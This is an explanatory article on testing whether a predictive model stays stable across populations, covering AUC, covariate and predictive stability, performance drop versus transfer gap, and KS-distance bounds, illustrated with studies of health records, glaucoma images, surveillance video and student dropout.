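# Testing Whether a Predictor Stays Stable Across Populations: Conditional Stability and AUC Gaps

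## What does it mean for a predictor to be stable across populations?

A predictor is a rule that turns information about a case into a number, where a higher number means some outcome is more likely. Hospitals use predictors to identify patients at risk of a heart attack, and email providers use them to catch spam. A predictor is usually built with data from one group of cases and then applied to another, where it may perform badly even if it did well on the first. Testing for stability across populations means measuring that drop in performance and finding out where it comes from. Medical statisticians, fairness researchers and machine learning researchers have worked on this problem, often measuring performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

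A hospital network might build a score for heart attack risk from its patients' past diagnoses and prescriptions. A diagnosis enters the record only when a person goes to a doctor and the doctor writes it down, so the score reflects how often people seek care as well as how ill they are. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have badly diseased arteries and a nearly empty record, and the score will then rank that person as low risk. *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models* (Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018) compares scores built from records with scores built from electrocardiograms, which measure the heart's activity directly.

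Medical records strongly reflect how hospitals deliver care. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order in the record was associated with higher or lower odds of survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests that improved on predictions from age, sex and race, the timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm, because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well. If a hospital began drawing routine samples before dawn, this pattern would break down even if patients'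 health stayed the same.

Records are also less complete for some patients than for others. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared the self-reported health of 134,513 Americans with their records. On average, the records were missing 2.0 self-reported conditions for people who had put off care or had trouble affording it, and 1.7 for everyone else. Newer and larger models learn from the same kind of records. *EHR2Path* (2025), a model that forecasts a patient's course through hospital, predicts the next *recorded* state. The paper acknowledges that the model therefore learns a combination of the patient's condition and the hospital's habits of measuring and documenting.

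### Scores, prevalence and the AUC

In this field, a population is a group of cases with its own joint distribution of features and outcome, which is how often each combination of feature values and outcome occurs. It may be a hospital, a group of patients or a dataset. P is the population where the model was trained, and Q is another population. The score is the number a model gives each case. Cases with the outcome are positive, the rest are negative, and the prevalence is the share of cases that are positive.

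The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives above a cutoff on the score (the sensitivity) against the share of negatives above it (the false positive rate), for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. Medical papers often call the AUC the c-statistic.

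We can work out the AUC by hand when there are only a few cases. Suppose two patients who had heart attacks scored 0.8 and 0.4, and three patients who did not scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one positive and one negative.

| | Negative, 0.6 | Negative, 0.3 | Negative, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive, 0.8** | right order | right order | right order |
| **Positive, 0.4** | wrong order | right order | right order |

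Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the second positive had scored 0.6, it would have tied with the top negative, and the AUC would have been 5.5/6, about 0.92. For n₁ positives with scores s₁ and n₀ negatives with scores s₀, the general formula is

AUC = (1 / n₁n₀) × Σ [1 if s₁ > s₀; ½ if s₁ = s₀; 0 otherwise],

where the sum runs over all pairs. Only the order of the scores enters. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUC at 0.83, so a good AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% risk.

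The AUC doesn't depend on prevalence either. If we replace each of the three negatives with ten that have the same score, prevalence falls from 2 in 5 to 2 in 32. The six pairs become sixty, and fifty of them are in the right order, so the AUC is still 5/6. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) points out that the AUC depends only on the distribution of scores among positives and the distribution among negatives. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that two populations have the same AUC if positives have the same distribution of features in both, and so do negatives. The share of each group above any cutoff is then the same in both populations, so their ROC curves are the same.

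In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether the AUC depends on how common positives are. They drew 10,000 cases at a time, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each set-up a thousand times. The median AUC stayed the same. At the same point on the ROC curve, however, precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, fell from 0.87 when one case in ten was positive to 0.39 when one in a hundred was. In a finite sample, the AUC can still vary by chance when positives are very rare, since there are few of them to average over.

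Outside simulations, a change in prevalence usually comes with other changes in the population. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a test's performance varies with the kind of people who take it. Their example is a pregnancy test that looks better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy, who are harder for any test to classify. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant association between prevalence and a test's sensitivity or specificity (the share of negatives below the cutoff). The kind of people who were ill or healthy probably varied in those studies along with prevalence, so the finding doesn't contradict the proof.

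A population's case mix is the distribution of its features, including how much they vary. Case mix can change the AUC substantially. A score that relies on age will rank patients well in a practice where their ages range from 20 to 90, and poorly in a clinic where everyone is over 80, even if each year of age adds the same risk in both places.

### How two populations can differ

The joint distribution of the features x and the outcome y can be split in two ways. The first is P(x) × P(y|x), how common each set of features is times how often the outcome occurs given those features. The second is P(y) × P(x|y), the prevalence times the distribution of features within each outcome. The standard kinds of shift change one factor in a split and hold the other fixed.

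In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the cartoons look very different from the training photographs.

In label shift, the prevalence P(y) changes while the distribution of features within each outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used where only 10% is spam. This change in prevalence alone lowers the probability that a message containing a given phrase is spam. Suppose the phrase occurs in 40% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail. By Bayes' rule, a message containing it has a 91% chance of being spam when half of all mail is spam, but only a 53% chance when 10% is.

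A changed relationship, also called concept shift, is a change in P(y|x) that prevalence cannot account for. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary by region across the United States. A model that learns which drinks customers call "soda" in one region will make mistakes in another, even on identical drinks. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time, so the same symptoms may lead to a diagnosis in one decade but not the next.

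Pure cases are rare, so the taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) ends with a category for every other kind of shift. All of these shifts could affect the heart attack score at once. People who seldom see a doctor have emptier records and may have heart attacks at a different rate, and an empty record is weaker evidence of good health for them than for frequent visitors.

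### Three meanings of "stable"

In the loosest sense, a predictor is stable if it has the same AUC in both populations, meaning its score ranks positives above negatives as often in Q as in P. That is enough for an emergency department that only wants to see the riskiest patients first.

A stricter requirement is that, among cases with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in both populations. Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan call this covariate stability. It matters when one cutoff is used everywhere, because it guarantees that the cutoff has the same true positive and false positive rates in both populations. They use predictive stability to mean that cases with the same score have the same outcome rate in both populations. A doctor who tells a patient "your ten-year risk is 10%" depends on this. Calibration is a separate property that requires the score to *equal* the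 outcome rate. A predictively stable score can be wrong by the same amount in both populations.

Covariate stability implies equal AUC, because the AUC depends only on the distributions that covariate stability holds fixed. Otherwise, one of these properties can hold without another. When the share of spam falls, the spam phrase keeps its AUC and its covariate stability but loses its predictive stability. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a stylized example in which sepsis affects 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of the others, and a warning flag correctly indicates whether a patient has sepsis nine times in ten. Predictive stability fails: 67.6% of flagged patients die at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, because false alarms make up more of the flags where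 sepsis is rarer. Covariate stability also fails, since the flag marks 61% of the patients who die at the first hospital and 82% at the second. Yet the AUC computed from the same frequencies is 0.71 at both.

Real data can show much the same pattern. Zink and colleagues built a model to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes and found no significant difference in AUC between people with good and poor access to care. But at the model's cutoff, it identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard access, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. Specificity was slightly higher in the two groups with poor access. We would expect these differences if people with poor access get lower scores whether or not they go on to develop diabetes. The evidence for an equal AUC is weak, however, because only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in the sample developed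 the disease, and with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real gap.

### Single features as scores

The score in these definitions can be a model's output or a single measurement, such as age, cholesterol or white blood cell count. Medical statisticians routinely compute the AUC of measurements like these individually. An analyst can therefore run the same tests on one feature, a group of features or a finished model.

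*ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* notes that a single feature with an AUC near 0 is a good predictor read backwards, and reversing its sign fixes this. The analyst should choose the sign in P and keep it in Q. A feature with an AUC of 0.7 in P and 0.3 in Q predicts in opposite directions in the two populations, and choosing the better sign separately in each would give 0.7 both times and hide the reversal. Some features have no single direction. In the Boston data, Agniel and colleagues found survival of 94.3% among patients with a normal white cell count, 86.7% with a low one and 87.9% with a high one. The raw count would be a poor score there, and its distance from the normal range would be a better one.

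Missing values can be a bigger problem. Databases often store a placeholder such as −1 when nobody ordered a test, and Shahin and colleagues show that the column then records exactly who had the test. If such a lactate column is used as a score, every untested patient ties for the lowest score. Its AUC will partly measure how well doctors guessed who was ill, and it may change between hospitals because their doctors order tests differently.

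## How much AUC is lost when a model is tested on another population?

To measure the loss between two populations, we train a model on each and test each model on both populations. In Miller and colleagues' notation, G(P,Q) is the AUC of the model trained on P and tested on Q. A train-by-test table has one row per training population and one column per test population. The diagonal entries, G(P,P) and G(Q,Q), are AUCs on cases from the training population that were held out of training. The off-diagonal entries are AUCs on other populations. Here is an invented example with two hospitals.

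| | Tested on P | Tested on Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on P** | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| **Trained on Q** | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The table can have any number of populations, and it works equally well for a detector that reads a language model's internal states.

### Performance drop and transfer gap

The performance drop is a comparison along a row. It is the AUC of one model at home minus its AUC elsewhere:

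G(P,P) − G(P,Q) = 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08.

The transfer gap is a comparison down a column. It is the AUC of the locally trained model minus the AUC of the imported one, both on the same test population:

G(Q,Q) − G(P,Q) = 0.74 − 0.72 = 0.02.

Suppose a model has a published AUC of 0.80 at hospital P. The performance drop is how far its AUC at hospital Q falls below 0.80. The transfer gap is how much higher Q's AUC would be if it trained its own model instead of using P's. The transfer gap is harder to measure because Q needs enough local cases with known outcomes to train a model, and a hospital with that many cases may not need to import one.

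Subtracting the transfer gap from the performance drop cancels G(P,Q) and leaves

G(P,P) − G(Q,Q) = 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06.

The difference in how hard the two populations are to predict accounts for 0.06 of the 0.08 drop in the example. Q is harder, since even a model trained on Q reaches an AUC of only 0.74. How hard a population is to predict depends on the features, the type of model and the amount of training data. If hospital Q had only a few hundred records, its own model might be poor because it had too little data, and the transfer gap would look small.

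The model trained on Q does slightly better on P (0.76) than on Q (0.74), so its performance drop is −0.02. But the model trained on P reaches 0.80 on the same patients from P, so the transfer gap on P is 0.04, twice the gap on Q. Looking only at the performance drop would miss this loss.

In *Transfer learning for multi-center classification of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, Cheplygina, Pino Peña and colleagues (2017) trained models to recognize the disease on 600 lung scans from a Danish screening trial and on two sets of scans from Denver, of 120 and 67. The Danish model had an AUC of 0.790 on Danish scans and 0.784 on the larger Denver set, a drop of only 0.006. But the model trained on that Denver set reached 0.884 there, so the transfer gap was 0.10. In the opposite direction, the Denver model fell from 0.884 to 0.674. About 0.12 of this 0.21 drop was transfer gap, and the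 other 0.09 arose because the Danish scans were harder to classify. The Danish trial included many people with mild disease, whose lungs are easy to mistake for healthy ones. When the researchers removed all but the mild cases from the Denver sets, the best AUCs there also fell to around 0.8.

When a single feature such as age is used directly as a score, training only chooses its sign. If the best sign is the same in both populations, the two rows of the table are identical and the transfer gap is zero. Any performance drop then means the feature separates positives from negatives less well in Q. For the earlier feature with AUCs of 0.7 in P and 0.3 in Q, the best signs differ. Flipping the sign in Q raises the AUC there from 0.3 to 0.7, so the transfer gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

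Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) computed both quantities for language models in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, calling them "source drop" and "target drop". They covered more than 14,000 shifts between kinds of text, with 21 models and seven tasks. They used measures other than the AUC, but the arithmetic is the same. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For models trained further on this task, differences in difficulty explained 83% of the variation in the performance drop but only 6% in the transfer gap. The 83% is partly due to how the drop is defined, since the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms that add up to it. The corresponding figure was only 34% when the models judged whether reviews were favorable. Still, researchers often test robustness on deliberately difficult datasets and report only the performance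 drop, which can make a model look more fragile than it is.

### What an average hides

A common summary of a table is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the off-diagonal entries. In the hospital example, this is 0.77 − 0.74 = 0.03. When every population is used for both training and testing, this difference equals both the mean performance drop and the mean transfer gap. Each diagonal entry counts equally often as the home result and as the local result, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

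The average doesn't show how the loss differs by direction, or how large the worst loss is. The two performance drops in the example, 0.08 and −0.02, average 0.03, but neither hospital would see a drop of that size. The worst loss can also be far from the mean. When Calderon and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on reviews, its scores fell by an average of 3.0 points out of 100 between one kind of review and another, but the worst single performance drop was 13.9 points and the worst transfer gap was 19.8.

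### What makes a table fair

A difference between two entries should come from the populations, not from how researchers trained or tested the models. One requirement is that the training sets be the same size. On the smaller Denver set, the model imported from the larger Denver set had an AUC of 0.956 and the local model had 0.931, so the transfer gap was negative. Cheplygina and colleagues attributed this to the imported model's larger training set of very similar scans, and suggested repeating the comparison with training sets of equal size. Miller and colleagues used 7,000 training patients from each of their two groups. Equal sizes isolate the effect of the population, but a small hospital deciding whether to import a model should compare that model with the one it could train on its own smaller dataset.

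The diagonal AUCs must come from held-out cases. Testing a model on its own training cases rewards memorization, which inflates the diagonal AUCs and therefore both the performance drop and the transfer gap. The same can happen if images from one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

A comparison down a column should also use the same test cases for every model. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready, includes a comparison that does not. The researchers tested a model on all of a hospital's cases if that hospital had supplied no training data, and on a smaller test subset if it had. At one site, the median number of test cultures was 18,869 for the model trained elsewhere and 3,729 for the model trained on pooled data. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not match patients, and they also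 ran a version that tested every training strategy on the same cultures.

If sites define an outcome differently, a model from one site may appear to fail at another because it predicts something slightly different. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, put 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems into a common format and defined 12 outcomes identically across them, such as anemia as a hemoglobin level below 7.0 g/dL. Models built with LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method, had a mean AUC of 0.793 at the site where they were trained and lost 0.079 at other sites. A generative model that learns to predict the next event in a patient's record started at 0.810 and lost 0.025. These losses may not be comparable, though. The generative model produces a summary of each patient, and a separate logistic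 regression turns it into a prediction. The paper describes fitting this regression on each site's own training set. If the researchers also did this in the cross-site tests, the generative model's predictions drew on training data from the test site, while LightGBM's did not.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying shifts between populations, uses a home comparison chosen case by case, because practical constraints often ruled out the ideal one. It includes only datasets with large performance drops, so it cannot show how common such drops are.

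Finally, researchers should repeat the training with different seeds. Most training procedures involve random choices, such as the order of the cases, and the seed is the number that controls them. With a single run per cell, an effect of the seed can be mistaken for a difference between populations.

### Glaucoma photographs

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained image-recognition networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. They used three public datasets: ACRIMA (705 images), ORIGA (650) and RIM-ONE DL (485). On each dataset they trained five network designs with three random seeds per design, giving 45 networks in total, and they tested every network on all three datasets. The table gives the mean AUC over designs and seeds.

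| | Tested on ACRIMA | Tested on ORIGA | Tested on RIM-ONE DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on ACRIMA** | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| **Trained on ORIGA** | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| **Trained on RIM-ONE DL** | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

Mean AUC is 0.913 on the diagonal and 0.702 off it. The researchers computed this drop separately for each of three random seeds and found a mean of 0.211, with a standard deviation of 0.030 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.135 to 0.286. They warn that three seeds give wide intervals and weak tests, and they found no reliable difference between the five network designs. The interval covers only the randomness of splitting the data and training the networks. All three seeds used the same outside images, so it does not measure how much the drop would vary with other datasets.

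The rows and columns of the table lead to different conclusions about ORIGA. The AUC of networks trained on ACRIMA dropped by 0.296 when they were tested on ORIGA, but the transfer gap was only 0.106, because ORIGA is hard even for networks trained on it. Networks trained on ORIGA had the smallest mean performance drop, 0.058, which Rahman and colleagues attribute mostly to their low AUC on ORIGA itself. On the other two datasets, the ORIGA-trained networks trailed networks trained on those datasets by 0.256 and 0.174.

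The comparison is not entirely fair because the entries in a column do not share the same test cases. The diagonal entries come from 15% of each dataset, between 73 and 106 images, while the off-diagonal entries come from whole datasets. The datasets also had no patient identifiers, so one of a patient's eyes may have been used for training and the other for testing. That could help explain the AUC of 0.998 on ACRIMA, and it would make the loss look larger than it is. The datasets may also have used different rules for diagnosing glaucoma. Without ACRIMA, the mean drop in AUC was still 0.133.

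A fourth dataset, G1020, shows why a small transfer gap can be misleading. Networks trained on the other three datasets had a mean AUC of 0.493 on G1020, at least 0.26 lower than on the datasets they were trained on. Networks trained and tested within G1020 had a mean of only 0.523. The transfer gap was about 0.03 because neither group of networks could predict the labels. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether the labels or their own image processing caused this failure.

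### Surveillance video

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested software that flags unusual events in surveillance video, such as a bicycle on a footpath. The software learns only from normal footage. An image model converts each training frame into a list of numbers, and a new frame gets a high score if it differs from the five most similar training frames. Rashidi trained on each of four datasets and tested on each of the four, using four existing image models, which gave 64 results. All detectors tested on a dataset scored the same frames. The table gives averages over the four image models.

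| | Tested on Ped1 | Tested on Ped2 | Tested on Avenue | Tested on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on Ped1** | 0.658 | 0.606 | 0.476 | 0.407 |
| **Trained on Ped2** | 0.461 | 0.845 | 0.449 | 0.384 |
| **Trained on Avenue** | 0.507 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.480 |
| **Trained on ShanghaiTech** | 0.560 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.695 |

The mean AUC is 0.704 on the diagonal and 0.499 off it. Rashidi describes the off-diagonal mean as no better than a coin flip, but the 48 entries behind it range from 0.340 to 0.714. An AUC of 0.340 means that the detector usually ranks a normal frame as more suspicious than an unusual one. Rashidi's explanation is that the detector has learned the background of its own scene, so it scores ordinary frames from a new scene as unusual. On three of the datasets, measuring distance from the normal frames in a different way produced almost the same loss (0.208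 instead of 0.202).

Transfer is also asymmetric. A detector trained on Ped2 has a mean AUC of 0.384 on ShanghaiTech, while one trained on ShanghaiTech has a mean AUC of 0.589 on Ped2. This difference of 0.205 is the largest of the six pairs, which average 0.113. Differences in difficulty affect this comparison too, because the two AUCs come from different test sets. Local detectors reach 0.845 on Ped2 and 0.695 on ShanghaiTech, a difference of 0.150. Compared with the local detector, the imported one loses 0.256 on Ped2 and 0.311 on ShanghaiTech, which leaves an asymmetry of only about 0.055.

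Rashidi also concludes that the best image model transfers worst, but the evidence for this is weak. DINOv2 had the highest mean AUC at home (0.725) and the largest loss (0.235), while ResNet-50 had the lowest AUC at home (0.686) and the smallest loss (0.175). Away from home, their AUCs were close, at 0.490 for DINOv2 and 0.511 for ResNet-50. About two-thirds of the difference between their losses comes from DINOv2's higher AUC at home.

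### Student dropout

The loss is sometimes smaller. An earlier study, *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023), predicted whether first-year students at four US universities would return the following fall. The universities could not share student records, so they agreed on a common data format and exchanged only trained models. At each university, the researchers tested the three imported models individually and as an ensemble that averaged their predictions. They tested all the models on students from a later year than those in the training data.

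Some single models lost substantial AUC. The model from university A had a transfer gap of 0.094 at university C, while the model from C had a gap of 0.015 at A. Both gaps are relative to the local model, so the difference between them is not because one university's students are harder to predict.

The ensemble had no statistically detectable transfer gap at any of the four universities. In the table, a positive gap means the local model did better. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated gap.

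| University | Students in training data | Transfer gap of the ensemble | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| B | 1,000 | −0.025 | 0.062 |
| C | 20,000 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| D | 30,000 | −0.003 | 0.066 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that a university with no training data could get similar performance from other universities' models. The evidence for this is strongest at A, where the estimate is fairly precise. At C, the estimated gap of 0.050 would matter in practice, and its p-value of 0.096 is not far above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. At B, the local model was trained on only 1,000 students, which made it easier for the ensemble to match. At D, 98% of students returned, so there were few dropouts to test on, and a true gap of 0.10 could easily have gone undetected.

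## Do the scores behave the same way in both populations?

A train-by-test table shows how well a score ranks the cases in each population. The AUC can stay almost the same even when the scores differ between populations, for instance when everyone in one population scores lower. Miller and colleagues proposed two statistics that compare the scores themselves, one for covariate stability and one for predictive stability. We compute each by applying one trained model to held-out cases from P and from Q and comparing the results.

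Suppose a hospital has a three-level heart attack score built from medical records. P is 500 patients who visit often, and Q is 500 patients who seldom visit and have emptier records. In each group, 100 patients later have a heart attack.

| Score | Positives in P | Negatives in P | Positives in Q | Negatives in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20 | 200 | 40 | 280 |
| **Medium** | 30 | 120 | 30 | 80 |
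| **High** | 50 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

### Comparing cases with the same outcome

Miller and colleagues measure departures from covariate stability with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the scores in the two populations. A cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the share of cases that score at or below it. The KS distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if every score in one population is below every score in the other.

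We compute the KS distance separately for each outcome. Among positives, 20% have a low score in P and 40% in Q, and 50% have a low or medium score in P and 70% in Q. Both gaps are 0.20, so the KS distance is 0.20. Among negatives, the low-score shares are 50% in P and 70% in Q, and the low-or-medium shares are 80% and 90%. The larger gap is 0.20, so the KS distance is also 0.20.

The KS distance among positives is the largest difference in sensitivity between P and Q at any single cutoff, and the distance among negatives is the largest difference in false positive rate. If the hospital flags only high scores, it will catch 50% of heart attacks in P and 30% in Q, a difference equal to the KS distance of 0.20 among positives.

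The KS distance is therefore at least as large as the difference at any single cutoff. In the diabetes study by Zink and colleagues, sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points lower among people who had delayed care than among people with standard access, so the KS distance among positives in that sample must be at least 0.094. When the researchers added patients' self-reported conditions to the model, sensitivity rose by 11.2 percentage points among people who had trouble affording care, and the gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared. This fits the idea that missing diagnoses had been lowering these patients' scores.

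Like the AUC, the KS distance depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if we rescale the score in the same way in both populations. Because it measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, a score that differs at a single cutoff can have the same distance as one that differs at every cutoff, so the curves are worth checking too. Two random samples from the *same* population will nearly always have a distance above zero, so a small distance needs a significance test before we treat it as evidence that the populations differ.

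Analysts also use the same statistic to compare positives with negatives within one population, as *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification* (2016) describes, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In that use, a large distance is good because it means the score separates the two outcomes. Here we compare the positives in one population with the positives in the other, and do the same for the negatives, so a small distance is good.

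### Comparing cases with the same score

For predictive stability, the statistic is the difference between the outcome rates in P and Q at each score s:

PS(s) = P(y = 1 | s) − Q(y = 1 | s).

In the example, 20 of the 220 patients in P with a low score had heart attacks, a rate of 0.091, compared with 40 of 320 in Q, a rate of 0.125.

| Score | Outcome rate in P | Outcome rate in Q | Difference |
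|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.091 | 0.125 | −0.034 |
| **Medium** | 0.200 | 0.273 | −0.073 |
| **High** | 0.385 | 0.429 | −0.044 |

At every score, patients who seldom visit are at higher risk than frequent visitors. A doctor who learned what the score means from patients in P would underestimate the risk of patients in Q.

Miller and colleagues summarize the differences in one number by averaging them over an equal mixture of the two populations. Low scores make up 44% of P and 64% of Q, so they get a weight of 54%. Medium and high scores get weights of 26% and 20%. The average difference is −0.046.

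Large differences with opposite signs can cancel out in this average. If the outcome rate were 0.05 higher in Q for half of the mixture and 0.05 lower for the other half, the average would be zero. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, use a similar measure that avoids this problem by averaging the absolute difference between a group's outcome rate at a score and the overall rate at that score.

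Most scores have many more than three values, so an analyst has to group them into bins to estimate outcome rates. Miller and colleagues used five bins with equal numbers of test cases. If the bins are wide, patients from P may have higher scores than patients from Q within the same bin, and their outcome rates will then differ even if the score is perfectly stable. Narrow bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases. Outcome rates can't be compared at scores that occur in only one population.

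### How the distances limit the change in AUC

The score in the example has an AUC of 0.695 in P and 0.665 in Q. This difference of 0.03 is small compared with the KS distances of 0.20. There is a general relationship between them, which Miller and colleagues do not state but which follows from the definitions. For one fixed score, if KS₁ is the distance among positives and KS₀ the distance among negatives, then

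|AUC in P − AUC in Q| ≤ KS₁ + KS₀.

To derive this, we start with the positives and negatives of P and replace the negatives with those of Q. A positive with score s beats the share of negatives below s, plus half the share tied at s. This equals the average of the share below s and the share at or below s. Swapping the negatives changes each of these shares by at most KS₀, so their average also changes by at most KS₀. The AUC is the mean of these averages over all positives, so the same bound applies to it.

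Next, we replace the positives of P with those of Q. For a negative with a given score, the share of positives that score above it changes by at most KS₁, so the AUC also changes by at most KS₁. Adding the limits from the two steps gives the bound.

In the example, replacing the negatives with those from Q raises the AUC from 0.695 to 0.785, because negatives in Q have lower scores and positives outrank them more often. Replacing the positives as well lowers it to 0.665, because positives in Q also have lower scores. The changes of +0.09 and −0.12 mostly cancel, which is why scores can be lower for everyone in a population and leave the AUC almost unchanged.

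The AUC can also change by the full amount. Suppose a score ranks every positive above every negative in P. In Q, the negatives score the same as before, but 10% of the positives fall below all of them. KS₁ is 0.10, KS₀ is 0, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.90.

The bound implies that the AUC must be similar in the two populations if both distances are small, and that the score distributions must have changed if the AUC has changed a lot. The networks trained on ACRIMA's glaucoma photographs lost 0.296 of AUC on average when the researchers tested them on ORIGA, so the two KS distances must add up to at least 0.296 on average, even though nobody reported them. But we can't use the bound to infer stability from equal AUCs.

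*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a related guarantee from the features instead of the scores, using the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If the features of positives and the features of negatives each shift by a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, the paper gives a lower limit for the AUC based on a combined distance of √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). This works for any model. But unlike the KS bound, which needs only the scores, it requires the analyst to know how far the features can shift, and that is hard to estimate when there are thousands of features.

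The KS bound applies to one score in two populations, so it limits the performance drop but not the transfer gap, which compares two models. A perfectly stable model can still do worse in Q than a model trained there, if the local model can use information that was useless in P.

### Medical records and electrocardiograms

Miller and colleagues tried both statistics on emergency patients who had a troponin test. Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood, and doctors test for it to confirm a heart attack. Patients counted as positive if they had a result of at least 0.04 ng/mL within seven days of admission to the emergency department, and negative if their result was lower.

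The researchers split the patients by how many times they had visited any department in the hospital network during the previous year. High-use patients (P) had more than eight visits, and low-use patients (Q) had eight or fewer.

| | High-use patients (P) | Low-use patients (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training cases** | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| **Test cases** | 4,491 | 2,298 |
| **Positive test cases** | 941 (21.0%) | 276 (12.0%) |
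| **Mean age in the test set** | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| **Women in the test set** | 55.5% | 43.8% |

A figure caption in the paper says the high-use patients were more often male, but the paper's table of patients, from which these numbers come, contradicts it. The table also gives a prevalence of 17.7% in the high-use training set and 21.0% in the high-use test set. Random splitting would rarely produce a difference this large among so many independent cases, so the two sets may not be fully comparable.

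The researchers trained two models on each group. The records model used 2,372 yes-or-no features, each indicating whether a particular diagnosis or medication appeared in the patient's record in the past year. It was a set of boosted decision trees, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The electrocardiogram model was a neural network that used the raw electrical signal from three leads, recorded at the start of the emergency visit.

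Among the records models, the one trained on high-use patients had a significantly higher AUC on high-use patients than the one trained on low-use patients. On low-use patients, the one trained on low-use patients was only slightly better. One plausible reason is that low-use patients have few entries in their records, so a model trained on them has few long medical histories to learn from. For the electrocardiogram models, the training group made little difference on either set of patients.

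Among patients with the same troponin outcome, the KS distance between high-use and low-use patients was significantly smaller for electrocardiogram scores than for records scores. Miller and colleagues attribute this to differences in how patients seek care, which affect records more than electrocardiograms.

The electrocardiogram models did not have better predictive stability than the records models. The average difference in outcome rate was similar for both, at roughly 0.05 to 0.08, and the researchers detected a consistent bias in three of the four models. The full curves suggested that the records scores were, if anything, slightly more stable. The researchers consider these differences in outcome rate small and doubt that they explain much of the loss in AUC. The differences could still matter to a doctor who uses the score to estimate risk, since only 12% of low-use patients were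 positive.

This is good evidence that the records scores were less covariate-stable in this comparison, but the result may not hold for other comparisons. The researchers split patients by number of visits, which directly affects how full their records are, so this split is an especially hard test for the records scores. If the populations had been two hospitals with different electrocardiogram machines, the electrocardiogram scores might have been less stable. The researchers also used only one threshold, eight visits, within one hospital network. A threshold of two or twenty visits could give different distances.

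The comparison also changes both the type of data and the type of model, because the records model used decision trees and the electrocardiogram model used a neural network. The AUC results compare models trained on different groups, while each KS distance compares one model's scores across groups. The distances are consistent with patients' behavior causing the transfer gap, but they don't prove it.

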